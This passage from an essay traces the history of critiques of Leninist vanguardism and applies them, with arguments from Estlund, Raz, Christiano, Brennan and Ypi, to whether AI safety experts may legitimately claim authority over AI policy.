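Lenin wanted strict central control partly to protect the party from ambitious intellectuals. In the second part of the article, Luxemburg replied that such control would give them power, because in a young movement with few educated members, intellectuals will staff the centre. The early German socialists had tried both kinds of party, and the looser one, led by Bebel and Liebknecht, had done far more to awaken workers than Lassalle's centralised association.

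Luxemburg's evidence about strikes is weaker than it looks. The three episodes she picked show that new tactics can arise without a plan, but someone still has to choose among tactics and keep the movement going after the crowds go home. She concluded that a real workers' movement gains far more from its own mistakes than from "the infallibility of the cleverest Central Committee", but this is true only of mistakes that people survive and can learn from.

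### Lenin's reply

Lenin answered Luxemburg in September 1904 with an article that shared its title with his book, *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*. Kautsky refused to print it in *Neue Zeit*, and it first appeared in 1930. Lenin repeatedly wrote in it, "Actually that is not so". He said he had never called the Central Committee the party's only active nucleus, and that the Mensheviks had accused him of making it too weak. Luxemburg also blamed him for the rule that let the Central Committee organise local committees. He replied that his draft had not contained the rule, and that a commission on which his opponents held three of the five seats had added it.

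Lenin wrote that his real demand was for everyone to obey the congress's decisions until another congress changed them. The Mensheviks had lost the elections and then boycotted the central bodies. They had returned to *Iskra*'s editorial board without a vote of the congress, and now they were blocking a new congress. He asked Luxemburg whether she had ever seen a party whose minority ran its central institutions.

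Lenin had a good case on this point. He argued that leaders were accountable because members elected them and the losers accepted the result. But the delegates at that congress cast 51 votes, on behalf of underground organisations that most Russian workers had never joined. Lenin showed that a majority of delegates had supported him, but he did not say what entitled them to act for the working class, which was the harder part of Luxemburg's objection.

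### Trotsky: substitution, step by step

Leon Trotsky (1904) gave this objection its lasting name, substitutionism, in *Our Political Tasks*. He agreed that workers needed socialist theory and that the party needed secrecy, but he attacked the move from premise 4 to premise 5, in which people who set out to teach a class end up acting in its place.

His main example was a small incident at a legal congress on technical education in St Petersburg, which expelled two notorious reactionaries, Pronin and Stepanov. The party's Petersburg Committee had prepared the expulsion with sympathetic liberals. A propagandist told workers about it afterwards, and had no answer when one of them stood up, very moved, and asked, "But what are we going to do now?"

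In Trotsky's terms, the committee acted in the workers' name when it could have acted through them. He said it should have explained the coming congress to the workers' circles, drafted a resolution for them to discuss, and circulated it until hundreds or thousands had signed, with crosses in place of names. Each signer would have known that the congress had to answer to him. If the congress agreed, the workers would have won something themselves, and if it refused, they would have learned how far they could rely on liberal allies. The two reactionaries might have been out of the hall either way.

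Committees slip into this because Marxists believed that workers' true interests follow from their place in the economy, whatever the workers think. Someone who has worked out those interests from theory is easily tempted to treat them as the workers' consent. Trotsky compared such people to a man cashing a cheque at the bank of history. He replied that a party can count only on what workers consciously want and are organised to do.

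The same habit then spreads inside the party. First the organisation takes the place of the party's members, then the Central Committee takes the place of the organisation, and finally "the dictator" takes the place of the Central Committee. Trotsky traced this partly to the division of labour that Lenin admired. Printers, couriers and treasurers each did one job and trusted the centre to know how the jobs fitted together. Some committees held discussions where these people could debate policy, but Lenin's plan dropped the discussions as a danger to secrecy and let members send their views upwards instead. After a few years of this, hardly anyone below the top has practice in judging policy, and it seems natural to leave decisions to those who have.

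Trotsky quoted letters in which an *Iskra* supporter reported that his local committee had declared for the paper in 1902. The supporter discovered only afterward that the dissatisfied members did nearly all the agitation among workers and that few people could replace them. A month later he was calling his opponents "blockheads". Such committees dissolved groups that refused to follow them.

Trotsky also saw what could follow from premise 3, that the only choice is between socialist and bourgeois ideology. He wrote that orthodoxy had become a kind of absolute truth among *Iskra*'s followers: "Whoever challenged it was removed; whoever questioned it came under doubt."

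The charge predated his pamphlet. At the 1903 congress, Vladimir Akimov, an ally of the Economists, had warned that the leading organisation would push the class it led into the background. Lenin quoted the warning in his 1904 book to link his new critics with the Economists.

Trotsky said his sentence about the dictator largely described a possibility, which opposition had so far kept in check, though people often quote it as a prophecy of Stalin. He had no patience with referenda in the committees or with "democratic" fictions, and asked instead for closer ties between leaders and workers. This was a weak remedy, because leaders can loosen such ties whenever they like.

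### Bakunin and Michels on leaders who know more

Thirty years earlier, the Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin had made a similar objection to Marx. He rejected what became premise 4 because he thought no scholar could teach a people how to live after its revolution. He expected Marx's followers to set up a government by "a new and very small aristocracy of real or pretended scholars" (from his 1873 book, quoted in the anarchist *Review of Bakunin's Statism and Anarchy*). The review concedes that Bakunin was unfair to claim that Marx dreamed of dictatorship. His better argument was that even well-meaning rulers would produce a new ruling class.

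In a passage reprinted as *What is Authority*, Bakunin imagined a country that lets an academy of its finest scientists make the laws. He argued that because science is never complete, the laws would force people's lives to fit a theory that is partly wrong. People who understood why the laws were rational wouldn't need the academy, while those who obeyed out of reverence for a science they didn't understand would gradually lose the ability to judge for themselves. The academy's members would also come to care mainly about keeping their position, which would be safer the less the public understood.

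He had nothing against expertise. He wrote that he deferred to the bootmaker about boots, but reserved the right to consult several specialists and make up his own mind.

Marx replied in his private notes that a worker who takes public office remains a worker, just as a manufacturer who joins the town council remains a capitalist. The comparison fails because the manufacturer keeps his factory, while a worker who governs full-time leaves the workbench. Bakunin's own conduct is a bigger problem for his argument. He kept planning secret brotherhoods to steer a revolution, and people could not dismiss these leaders because they would not know who they were.

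The remedy Lenin attached to premise 5 was publicity and elections once a party could work openly. Robert Michels, a German sociologist, doubted that it would work. He had been a member of the German party, which had both publicity and elections, and in *Political Parties* (1911) he concluded that a small group ruled even there. He called this the iron law of oligarchy.

His explanation doesn't assume that the leaders have bad motives. Thousands of members can't run a newspaper, negotiate or prepare a budget together, so they appoint officials. The officials do this work every day and soon know far more about it than the members. They also control the party's press, its funds and the agenda of its meetings. Most members don't attend, because they are busy or are grateful to the officials for doing the work. The officials, who may have left factory jobs they would hate to go back to, start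 to put the organisation's safety ahead of its aims. Elections continue, but challengers lack the experience and the means to win, and any who do win come to behave like the officials they replaced.

Michels's "iron law" is too strong. In *Union Democracy* (1956), the sociologists Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied the American printers' union, where two organised parties competed for office and sitting leaders regularly lost. Members could turn to an opposition that had its own candidates and sources of news. Such unions were rare, though, so Michels had found a strong tendency, and an organisation has to build specific safeguards to resist it.

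### The Bolsheviks in power

The Bolsheviks seized power in Petrograd (now St Petersburg) on 7 November 1917. Two days later, their government gave itself the right by decree to close hostile newspapers. It promised to give up this power when normal conditions returned, but Soviet censorship lasted until 1990.

Later in November the new government let the election go ahead for a Constituent Assembly, which Russian socialists had demanded for years. More than 40 million people voted. The Socialist Revolutionaries, whose support came mainly from peasants, won about 40 per cent. The Bolsheviks won about 24 per cent, the liberal Kadets about 5 and the Mensheviks about 3, and much of the rest went to parties of the national minorities. Historians' totals differ a little because some returns are missing. In Petrograd and Moscow the Bolsheviks took nearly half the vote, so they could fairly claim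 to speak for a large share of urban workers, but not for the country as a whole.

The Assembly met on 18 January 1918. That day, troops fired on a crowd marching in its support. When the majority refused to endorse the new government's programme, the Bolsheviks walked out. Before dawn, the commander of the guard told the chairman to end the session because his men were tired. The government dissolved the Assembly, which never met again in Petrograd.

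Lenin had given his reasons in theses the month before. He later appended them to a pamphlet against Kautsky, which Red Star Publishers (2017) reissued. He argued that the parties had drawn up their candidate lists before the Socialist Revolutionaries split, so peasants could not choose between the wing that backed the new government and the wing that opposed it. He also considered the soviets, the elected councils of workers, soldiers and peasants, a higher form of democracy than any parliament.

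The complaint about the lists was fair, and Luxemburg asked why, in that case, the Bolsheviks had not simply held a new election. She wrote this in a German prison in 1918, in *The Russian Revolution*, which a colleague published after her death. She warned that without elections, a free press and open argument, public life would die out and a few dozen leaders would rule, with nobody able to correct them. "Freedom is always and exclusively freedom for the one who thinks differently," she wrote. She still supported the revolution, and the left-communist history *1903-1904* quotes her declaring in the same year that the future everywhere "belongs to Bolshevism".

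Kautsky, whom Lenin had cited as an authority in 1902, was harsher. In *The Dictatorship of the Proletariat* (1918), he argued that a sound decision requires hearing all sides first, and that dictatorship forbids the discussion that democracy requires.

The soviets did not make up for the lost Assembly. Mensheviks and Socialist Revolutionaries won soviet elections in a number of provincial cities in the spring of 1918, and the Bolsheviks broke up several of those soviets. Trotsky, who had joined the Bolsheviks in 1917 and later disowned his 1904 pamphlet, now defended what he had attacked in it. In a 1920 reply to Kautsky, published in America as *Dictatorship vs. Democracy* (1922), he argued that when the party ruled in place of the working class there was really no substitution, because the Communists expressed the workers' fundamental interests.

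In March 1921 the party's tenth congress banned factions, which were organised groups of members with their own platform. Sailors at the Kronstadt naval base were in revolt at the time, demanding free elections to the soviets. A secret clause let the Central Committee expel its own members by a two-thirds vote. Lenin seems to have regarded the ban as an emergency measure, and he opposed an amendment that would also have stopped members from electing congress delegates by platform. The ban remained in force after his death, and Stalin's majority used it against one opposition after another, expelling Trotsky from the party in 1927. By the end of the decade the last step of the sequence Trotsky had described in 1904 was more or less complete.

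### Doctrine or circumstances

Historians disagree about what caused this. Some blame the doctrine, and their best evidence is the timing. The Bolsheviks restricted the press within days of taking power and closed the Assembly months before the civil war reached full scale in the summer of 1918. They banned factions after defeating the main White armies. Under Premise 3, they could also describe anyone who voted for another party as being under bourgeois influence.

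The other camp blames war and isolation. The new state faced a German advance, then civil war, foreign troops and a blockade. Petrograd had lost well over half its population by 1920 as workers left for the army or for villages with food, so the class in whose name the party ruled was shrinking. The Bolsheviks had counted on a revolution in Germany, but it failed. Luxemburg gave these pressures great weight. She thought the real danger would come when the Bolsheviks presented measures forced on them by necessity as a model for everyone else. Defenders of Lenin add that the party of 1917 was large, open and quarrelsome. Two of its leaders, Zinoviev and Kamenev, publicly opposed the seizure of power and soon held high office again. If Draper and Lih read the 1902 pamphlet correctly, Lenin was not planning a dictatorship of committees when he wrote it.

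Kautsky also believed that socialist consciousness had to be brought to workers from outside, but he still defended parliamentary democracy. In Georgia the Mensheviks, who came out of the same Russian party, won an election in 1919 and governed alongside legal opposition parties until the Red Army invaded in 1921. Georgia was small and its Mensheviks were popular, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that believing one has the correct theory does not by itself produce a dictatorship. War does not explain everything either, given the dates. Most likely the doctrine gave the leaders a reason to set aside an election they had lost, and the war then made it much easier to keep refusing to hold another.

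A single case cannot show how often such groups end this way, and people who study vanguards pick this one because it ended badly. In Portugal in 1974, a secret movement of junior officers overthrew a dictatorship and publicly promised an election within a year. Other organised parties were waiting to hold them to that deadline. The officers held the election on the first anniversary of the coup, although many of the more radical ones disliked the likely result, and moderate parties won. The officers kept a veto over some laws until 1982.

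The Russian case shows that sincere intentions are not enough. In 1905 Lenin promised a party built entirely on elections as soon as Russia was free. Trotsky took part in substitution although he understood it very well.

### Four warning signs

The critics disagreed about a lot, but between them they noticed four things an outsider can look for in any group that claims to lead because it knows better.

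1. No feedback from those led. The group decides first and finds out afterwards what the affected people think, as the Petersburg Committee did. It may publish a great deal and still have this fault. A useful test is to ask for one important decision that it changed because outsiders objected.
2. Power held "for now". The group says it will step back once the public is ready or the emergency is over, but it names no date and leaves itself to judge when that moment has come. Temporary powers are much less worrying when they expire on a fixed day and only somebody else can renew them.
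3. Dissent treated as ignorance. The group explains disagreement by what is wrong with the people who disagree: they have not read enough, or somebody has misled or paid them. Sometimes this is true. The sign is that the group cannot name a single well-informed opponent, or say what evidence would show that the opponent was right.
4. No way to remove the leaders. People may complain, but they cannot dismiss the leaders, overrule them or take the power away. This hardly matters while a group only argues in public. Once it drafts rules or blocks decisions it matters a great deal, and a formal right of removal is worth little if, as Michels found, the leaders also control the information and the money that a challenger would need.

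## Step one: state what authority is claimed and whether knowledge can justify it

A claim such as "AI safety experts should lead on AI policy" is easier to judge when it specifies who would lead, on whose behalf, on which issues, and at which of the five levels of influence.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for delaying superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task) until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group's researchers believe nobody can prevent superintelligence altogether, but that a slower pace would let the world get ready. The group's own role is at the first level: "The AI Futures Project argues in public, on behalf of everyone, for slower AI research." Hardly anybody could object to that. But to carry out the proposal, somebody would have to stop companies from going faster, which is the fourth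 level. The sentence then reads: "Blank may block AI research that goes too fast, on behalf of everyone, until 2040." Congress, a federal office, an international body and a panel of people who share the group's outlook would each need a different defence, so a legislator should ask who fills the blank before discussing anything else.

People tend to be careless about whom a group claims to act for. A trade union speaks for members who joined it and can leave, while a group that says it acts for humanity speaks for billions of people who never asked it to, and perhaps for future generations, who cannot ask or object. The group may still be right about what would help them, but they have no way to stop it from claiming to represent them.

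A group should claim authority only over subjects it knows. Someone who can test whether a model helps people make a virus may not know how China would respond to an American pause. Both subjects come up in the same hearing, and a witness who is expert in the first can easily drift into the second without anyone noticing.

### Lenin's five premises and the AI safety case

Lenin's premise 1 was that workers could reach only trade-union consciousness by themselves. Some people in the AI safety community say something that sounds similar. Gabriel Alfour, who started a campaign on extinction risk for the advocacy group ControlAI, writes that most laypeople and policymakers have not heard of extinction risk or of what it would take to prevent superintelligence (*The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, 2026, whose title echoes the opening of the *Communist Manifesto*). But people who have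 not heard of something may understand it well once they do. Alfour criticises other AI policy groups for acting as if the public were hard to persuade, when in his view nobody has told the public much. Lenin similarly blamed revolutionaries for not telling workers enough. But Lenin also claimed that workers could not get further by themselves. Alfour makes no such claim about the public, and it would be hard to defend when most Americans say they are worried about AI as soon as a pollster asks.

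Premise 2, that the theory came from a few educated people, fits the AI case quite well. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their early readers worked out much of the argument before most computer scientists took an interest. But Marxists told workers what their real interests were, and many workers disagreed. AI safety advocates mostly tell people that a product might kill them, and nearly everyone already has an interest in staying alive. That makes the advocates' claim less presumptuous, at least until avoiding the danger requires people to give up something else they want.

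The stakes are very high in both cases. Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* describes the reaction when several Anthropic employees said online that the kinds of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can create superintelligent AI. If the employees are right, almost any precaution seems worth taking, and Lenin's followers felt much the same about a revolution that would free the working class.

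Premise 3, that people can choose only between socialist and bourgeois ideology, fits the AI safety community badly because the community has no single doctrine. Max Tegmark, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, wrote that the community has increasingly split into two camps, one of which wants to race to superintelligence "safely". The post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* quotes him and places most of effective altruism's money, power and influence in that camp, which is why the post's author no longer really identifies as an effective altruist. Lenin's party would have settled such a dispute at a congress and expected the losers to obey, but the AI safety community has no congress and no way to enforce the decisions of one. Still, the post also says that the racing camp seems to be on "the wrong side of history", and sorting people this way comes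 close to premise 3.

Premise 4 is that socialists must bring theory from outside. Much ordinary public education works the same way. A doctor who explains cholera to a town brings knowledge from outside most residents' experience, and they may be glad of it.

The comparison fails at premise 5. Lenin wanted a centralised, secret organisation of trained revolutionaries, whereas the AI safety community consists of separate charities, companies, university groups and individuals who publish constantly and often quarrel. They also stick to legal politics. Transformer reported that when someone attacked an AI chief executive, safety insiders condemned the attack, while some opponents of AI outside the community celebrated it. Lenin also wanted to overthrow the state, while most AI safety advocates want it to regulate more. Relying on the state is reassuring in one way, because voters can remove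 a government, but if the advocates' theory is wrong, the law will impose the mistake on people who never accepted the theory.

### Who calls it vanguardism

Lincoln Cannon, a philosopher and software engineer who co-founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association, made the comparison in *The Vanguardism Trap* in August 2026. A friend had told him of a "stench of fascism" among the rationalists around Yudkowsky. Cannon thinks vanguardism is a better name, but he agrees with his friend about how it arises. If clear thinking is a scarce skill that people can train and test, those who have it can turn their advantage into political authority. Cannon finds the same danger in Plato's philosopher-kings, in the Calvinist idea of an elect, and in the misuse of priesthood authority in his own Mormon tradition.

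He thinks only a minority of rationalists believe that ethics can be deduced from good reasoning. Many more, in his view, make the subtler mistake of assuming that because they understand the facts and risks most clearly, they should also decide between other people's values. He counters with the American philosopher John Dewey, who saw democracy mainly as a way for people to form and change their values and so decide what to do with the facts.

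Cannon is convincing about the temptation but gives little evidence that people have yielded to it. He says many rationalists want central control of AI in the name of safety, but he doesn't name a person or a proposal. He fears control by thinkers who answer to nobody, which is very different from central control by an office that Congress can abolish. His remedy is decentralisation, but if a technology is dangerous enough, spreading control of it widely lets any one careless owner put everyone else at risk.

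A LessWrong commenter argued that AI researchers resemble Leninists because they see themselves as a vanguard, have a utopian vision, and brush off criticism in the belief that history is heading one way regardless. Another objected that likening a group to a bad one adds nothing, because if the shared property is bad, one can say so directly. The objector thought the property here was paternalism, which Leninists share with governments, global health charities, civil engineers and mothers. The objector added that paternalism needs a strong justification, especially when it overrides what people want rather than helping them get it by means they don't understand. The first commenter answered that society accepts those other paternalists as legitimate.

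The objector is right that a likeness to Lenin proves nothing by itself, so the four warning signs from Lenin's critics describe conduct that anyone can check. The exchange was also about AI researchers in general, including those who build the systems. When an AI company decides to train a more powerful model, within whatever the law allows, it makes a decision for the public at the fifth level. If vanguardism means acting for everyone on one's own judgement, the companies come closer to it than a charity that writes to senators.

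AI safety advocates can reply to Cannon that everybody who campaigns for a law thinks they know something that others have missed. The doctors who first campaigned against smoking knew more about lung cancer than most smokers did, and nobody calls them a vanguard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes between theoretical and practical authority. A theoretical authority, such as a doctor making a diagnosis, gives people a reason to believe something, which is what an advocate tries to do. A practical authority issues directives that give people a reason to act. The advocates' reply works for the first level and usually for the second. It fails for advisers whom officials cannot check, like the doctor in the swimming-pool example, because their advice works as a directive.

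### Being right does not make anyone the boss

The American philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2007) that knowledge alone does not confer a right to rule. He accepts that a political decision can be good or bad, and that a few people are better than the rest of us at telling which, but he denies that this entitles them to give orders. He calls the inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and objects, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

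Although we obey doctors, a surgeon who knows that a patient needs an operation may not force her to have it. The surgeon's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most people have never consented to be governed by anyone in particular. So an expert who claims the right to govern needs some further principle that turns knowledge into authority.

Knowing best does not by itself give anyone the right to make and enforce laws. In an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund used religion to test the principle that it does. If the principle were true, Estlund wrote in Cato Unbound's *Expert/boss fallacy* (2006), we could find out whether Catholics had a right to rule by deciding whether Catholicism was correct. If Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to decide. Most people would reject this, including many Catholics, and the argument is no better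 when applied to economists or AI safety researchers.

Estlund's principle is that a claim to rule must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. He excludes the views of racists and madmen, who would otherwise have a veto, but counts many mistaken views as qualified. A computer scientist who has read the arguments and thinks the risk of extinction is negligible may be badly wrong without being crazy or vicious. As long as such people exist, a group cannot justify its power over them by saying that it understands the risk.

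Estlund still thinks knowledge matters in politics. If fairness were all that mattered, a country could replace elections with coin tosses, which give nobody more influence over the result than anyone else. People reject this because they expect a vote after open discussion to do better than chance. Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial. Evidence, cross-examination and discussion make juries fairly good at finding the truth, and partly for that reason a verdict binds people even when it is wrong. A vigilante who kills an acquitted man does wrong even if the man was guilty. Similarly, suppose Congress hears both sides and rejects a bill that would have prevented a serious AI accident. The bill's supporters may keep saying that Congress was wrong and try to replace its members, but they may not break into a data centre to enforce the bill themselves.

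Caplan disagreed in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), writing that "because I know best" seemed a much more satisfactory answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us", and that the test of acceptability came close to defending democracy by assuming it. Estlund conceded in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that majorities boss people too and that some bosses are legitimate, but he denied that knowing best makes them so. Other philosophers doubt that anyone can draw a principled line between qualified and unqualified views, and this does seem to be the weak point in Estlund's theory. Even if the line fails, though, Caplan still needs a principle to explain why knowledge would justify power, and the Catholic example rules out the obvious one. Estlund's objection is therefore stronger than his theory. He also admits that the duty to accept wrong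 decisions has limits, but he does not try to say where they are. Someone who expects extinction will say that we have reached the limit, but that is an appeal to urgency and needs its own test.

### When obeying serves a person's own reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that authority must serve the people under it, a view he called the service conception. Its central condition is that a person would act better on the reasons she already has by treating the authority's directives as binding than by working out what to do herself. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) lists two more conditions. The authority must base its directives on reasons that already apply to the person, and the matter must be one where acting well is more important than deciding for oneself. For example, a panel of psychologists might choose people's friends better than they would themselves, but it would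 have no legitimate authority to do so, because it is more important that people choose their own friends.

When these conditions hold, the directive replaces the person's own weighing of the reasons. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, gives the example of a passenger who has a heart attack on a plane. A doctor on board can't perform the resuscitation himself, so he tells the passenger in the next seat what to do. She ought to do it because he says so, since she already has a duty to help and following his orders is the best way to fulfil it. If she pauses to weigh each instruction, she loses the benefit of having a doctor there.

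Raz's account justifies expert authority more readily than Estlund's, and an AI safety group could use it. A small company that wants to release a model safely but has nobody who knows how to test it may well do best to follow an outside evaluator's instructions exactly. But the account justifies authority only person by person and subject by subject. The same evaluator has no authority over engineers who understand the model better than she does. For this reason, Raz doubted that even states have all the authority they claim.

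He also thought that governments owe much of their authority to their ability to coordinate people. Suppose five AI companies would each prefer to slow down, but only if the others do too. Each would act better on its own reasons by obeying a common rule. Whoever makes the rule must understand enough to choose a sensible one, but above all must be someone all five will obey. A government can usually meet that requirement, but a research institute cannot, however expert it is.

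Raz added a condition that causes trouble for any expert group. People can benefit from an authority only if they can tell who it is, so its legitimacy "must be knowable to its subjects". Kirby finds passages in Raz's work that point the other way, but Viehoff takes the condition further, arguing that a person gains by following an expert only if identifying the expert is easier than answering the original question. Someone who could never make a shoe can easily feel whether it fits, but the only way to check somebody's record of moral judgements is to use one's own. People with different values will therefore reliably pick different moral experts, and no single expert will have authority over the whole country.

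Viehoff argues that expertise may be a good reason to give someone an office even though it is not the reason people must obey the officeholder. Congress might appoint an AI safety researcher to run a regulator because she knows more than the other candidates. Companies would then have to obey her because the law gave her office its powers, and they would owe the same obedience to a less knowledgeable successor. She could no longer give them orders after leaving office, even though she would know as much as before.

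Critics complain that Raz makes authority too easy to acquire. The philosopher Stephen Darwall imagined a financial adviser whose client would do better by following his every instruction. The client may be foolish to ignore him, but she does him no wrong, and he has no standing to demand that she comply. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that Raz's service conception cannot convincingly explain the authority of democratic decisions. Raz acknowledged in *The Problem of Authority* that his account might seem too thin. His account works best as a minimum requirement. To have a claim to command people, a group must show that obeying it would help them do what they already have reason to do, but it also needs someone with legitimacy to give it the job.

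### Citizens set the aims and experts find the means

Thomas Christiano, another American philosopher, divides the work between citizens and experts. He writes that citizens are in the "driver's seat" as long as they choose society's basic aims. Ivanković (2015) explains in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture* that these aims include everything people value for its own sake and the trade-offs between those values. Experts work out how to achieve the aims. Christiano gives them the technical work because ordinary people have their own jobs and following economics or law closely would be a second one, not because he thinks ordinary people are too stupid for it.

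Experts who are supposed to serve citizens' aims may quietly serve their own. Prijić-Samaržija (2015), in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*, describes the four checks on which Christiano relies:

- Solidarity. Citizens can trust experts who share their aims and come from similar backgrounds.
- Overlapping understanding. An economist can explain a theory to a policy analyst, who explains most of it to a politician's staff or a good journalist, who can explain the gist to voters. Nobody in the chain has to understand everything, and each can catch some of the previous person's errors.
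- Competition. Experts attached to rival parties look for the evidence that the other side left out.
- Sanctions. Experts who are careless or disloyal lose their reputation, their political support or their post.

All four checks could apply to AI. For instance, a model evaluator can explain a test to a Senate aide, and the aide can ask a sceptical engineer what is wrong with it. But if the same few organisations trained and funded every adviser the aide can reach, competition is missing and overlapping understanding is worth much less. Prijić-Samaržija adds that citizens need some evidence that the checks work, or else their trust is blind. This seems right, and is a good reason for advisers to publish who pays them and which of their past predictions failed.

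A small calculation shows where the line between aims and means falls. Suppose a country is considering whether to stop a technology. By stopping, it gives up a benefit B. With probability p, it also avoids a loss L that the technology would otherwise have caused. Stopping is worthwhile when the expected loss avoided is greater than the benefit given up:

p × L > B, which is the same as p > B/L.

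So B/L is a threshold. Anna and Ben have read the same research and agree that p is 5 per cent. Anna thinks the loss would be 10 times as bad as the benefit is good, so her threshold is 1/10, or 10 per cent. The risk is below that, so she wants to continue. Ben thinks the loss would be 100 times as bad, so his threshold is 1 per cent, and he wants to stop. They could study AI for another ten years, still agree on 5 per cent, and still vote differently on whether to continue.

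Expertise bears on p much more than on the ratio. Anna would change her mind if new research showed convincingly that the risk was 20 per cent, and Ben would if it showed that the risk was half a per cent. Part of the ratio is also factual, such as how many people would die or how many patients a delayed medicine would have saved. The rest depends on how much people care about things that no experiment can measure, and an AI researcher has no special standing to tell them how much to care. Ben may count the loss of all future generations, while Anna counts only people who are alive now. A woman with an incurable disease may give B more weight than a healthy man of twenty-five would.

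The formula assumes that stopping removes the whole risk. If other countries carry on, stopping may remove only a share r of the risk, and the threshold rises to B/(r × L). Suppose an American halt removed a tenth of the risk. Anna's threshold would then be 100 per cent and Ben's 10 per cent, so at a risk of 5 per cent neither would want to stop. The decision in this example therefore depends on the size of r, a question of fact that a diplomat or a specialist on China may well know more about than somebody who studies neural networks.

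When two people disagree about a policy, a journalist can therefore ask each what value of p would change their mind. If they name similar numbers but estimate p differently, their dispute is mostly about facts, and better evidence could settle it. If they name very different numbers, they disagree about values, about what a halt would achieve, or both, and more evidence about AI probably won't settle their disagreement.

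Experts can influence the ratio without meaning to. Ivanković notes that people often choose differently when the same options are worded differently. One adviser may speak of "a one in twenty chance that everyone dies" and another of "a 95 per cent chance of curing most diseases". They may have the same estimate in mind, but they will leave their listeners with quite different ratios. Christiano's distinction between aims and means is therefore useful but imperfect, and legislators should hear the options described by people who disagree.

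### Brennan's case for rule by the competent

The political philosopher Jason Brennan thinks this arrangement leaves too much power with people who don't know what they are doing. He defends epistocracy, which is rule by those who know more, or voting weighted by knowledge. He also starts with a jury. If jurors ignored the evidence, or convicted a man because they disliked his looks, everyone would agree that he had a right to a competent jury. Brennan argues that people have a right to a competent electorate too, because voters also impose serious decisions on people who cannot escape them, and many voters know very little about the issues.

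*Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a blog post by Caplan, notes that Brennan at first wanted uninformed and irrational voters to abstain voluntarily, and then argued that they should not have the vote. In *Against Democracy* (2016), Brennan discussed requiring voters to pass an exam, giving extra votes to those who know more, and keeping universal suffrage but adding a council of people who had passed a demanding test. The council could veto laws but not make them, which would put it at the fourth level of influence.

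In reply to Estlund, Brennan denies committing the expert/boss fallacy, the mistake of thinking that expertise is enough to entitle someone to power. He says only that incompetence is a reason to deny someone power over others, just as one can take a drunk man's car keys without claiming any right to drive his car.

If a country takes the vote away from some people, those who keep it rule the others. Estlund objects that the competent group may have other traits that distort its judgement. Caplan had allowed for race, class, gender and religion in his research on educated voters, but Estlund replied that we know to look for these four because past generations overlooked them, and that it would be reasonable to suspect others nobody has thought of yet. Christiano adds that extra power for the well-educated "must inevitably appear to many to give their interests greater weight", and he considers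 that unjust in itself.

Landa and Pevnick (2019) discuss another of Estlund's objections, that epistocracy formally and permanently subjects some people to others, whereas a person who loses one vote under majority rule may win the next. They answer that this may be a good defence of direct democracy but applies less neatly to representative democracy, where a few elected people also make the decisions for everyone else. That is a fair point, though voters can at least dismiss those few. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to the whole approach. Her *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) treats epistocracy as one of several "shortcuts" that bypass citizens' ignorance and disagreement but weaken their control over the laws they must obey.

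The objection about hidden traits is the hardest for Brennan to answer, because he cannot control for a bias that nobody has identified. Even if he could, his argument would do little for the AI safety community, because it does not support giving power to a group whose members chose one another. He wants a public test that anyone may take, and plenty of people who think AI risk is exaggerated would pass it. The test would cover how government works, so it would not identify people who understand neural networks, and many excellent AI researchers might fail it.

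### An avant-garde that has to persuade

Lea Ypi, a political theorist at the London School of Economics, has tried to develop a democratic version of the vanguard that keeps what is attractive in the idea. In *Global Justice and Avant-Garde Political Agency* (2012), she borrows the term avant-garde from the arts. Avant-garde artists see possibilities that most of their contemporaries do not, but they have no authority to make others admire their work. A political avant-garde, as Ypi describes it, responds to a crisis by offering a new account of what institutions are for. It then tries to win over fellow citizens and change those institutions through politics. She wants such groups to pursue global justice within existing states, where people share a language, a history and ways of making collective decisions.

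Ypi's avant-garde may be small and well ahead of public opinion, as Lenin's party was. But its ideas gain political force only when other citizens take them up, and those citizens may change them. Lenin thought a worker who heard the theory and rejected it was under bourgeois influence. For Ypi, if the public hears the case and remains unconvinced, the avant-garde has a reason to think again, or at least to argue better.

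This is probably the most flattering description the AI safety community could honestly give of itself. A few people noticed a possible danger early, and their successors are trying to get voters and legislators to take it seriously. The description fits as long as the community stays at the first two levels or gets any greater power from people who can take it back. Ypi's account is less helpful on money. A poor avant-garde has to persuade people one at a time, while a group with a billionaire donor can pay for staff in a hundred congressional offices before most voters have heard of it. The account also gives no guidance for a group that believes there is no time left for persuasion.

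### What each level needs

A group needs more than knowledge as soon as others cannot simply ignore it, and what it needs grows with each level.

| Level of influence | What would justify it | What the group's knowledge contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Arguing in public | Freedom of speech, which everyone has. The group should be open about its evidence and its funding. | It gives people a reason to listen. The group may speak even if it is wrong. |
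| 2. Advising officials | Officials invite the group, can reject its advice, and also hear informed people who disagree. | It is the main reason for the invitation, and covers only the subjects the group has studied. |
| 3. Drafting rules | Elected people have set the aims. The group marks which parts of its draft rest on facts and which on values, and someone independent checks the text, including what it leaves out. | It helps the group to find workable means. It does not settle the trade-offs. |
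| 4. Blocking decisions | A law creates the power, names the harm and the level of risk that trigger it, and provides for appeal and removal. | It is a good reason to appoint someone to the office. The power comes from the law. |
| 5. Deciding alone | Those affected, or their elected representatives, have clearly agreed to it for a limited purpose and time, and can end it. | It can never be enough, however much the group knows. |

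## Step two: test whether the group knows better

A group's knowledge is the main reason to ask it for advice, though knowledge doesn't give the group the right to rule. A legislator therefore has to find out whether members of the AI safety community know what they say they know. She can compare their past predictions with what happened, ask whether other specialists agree with them, and check whether those who agree reached their views independently.

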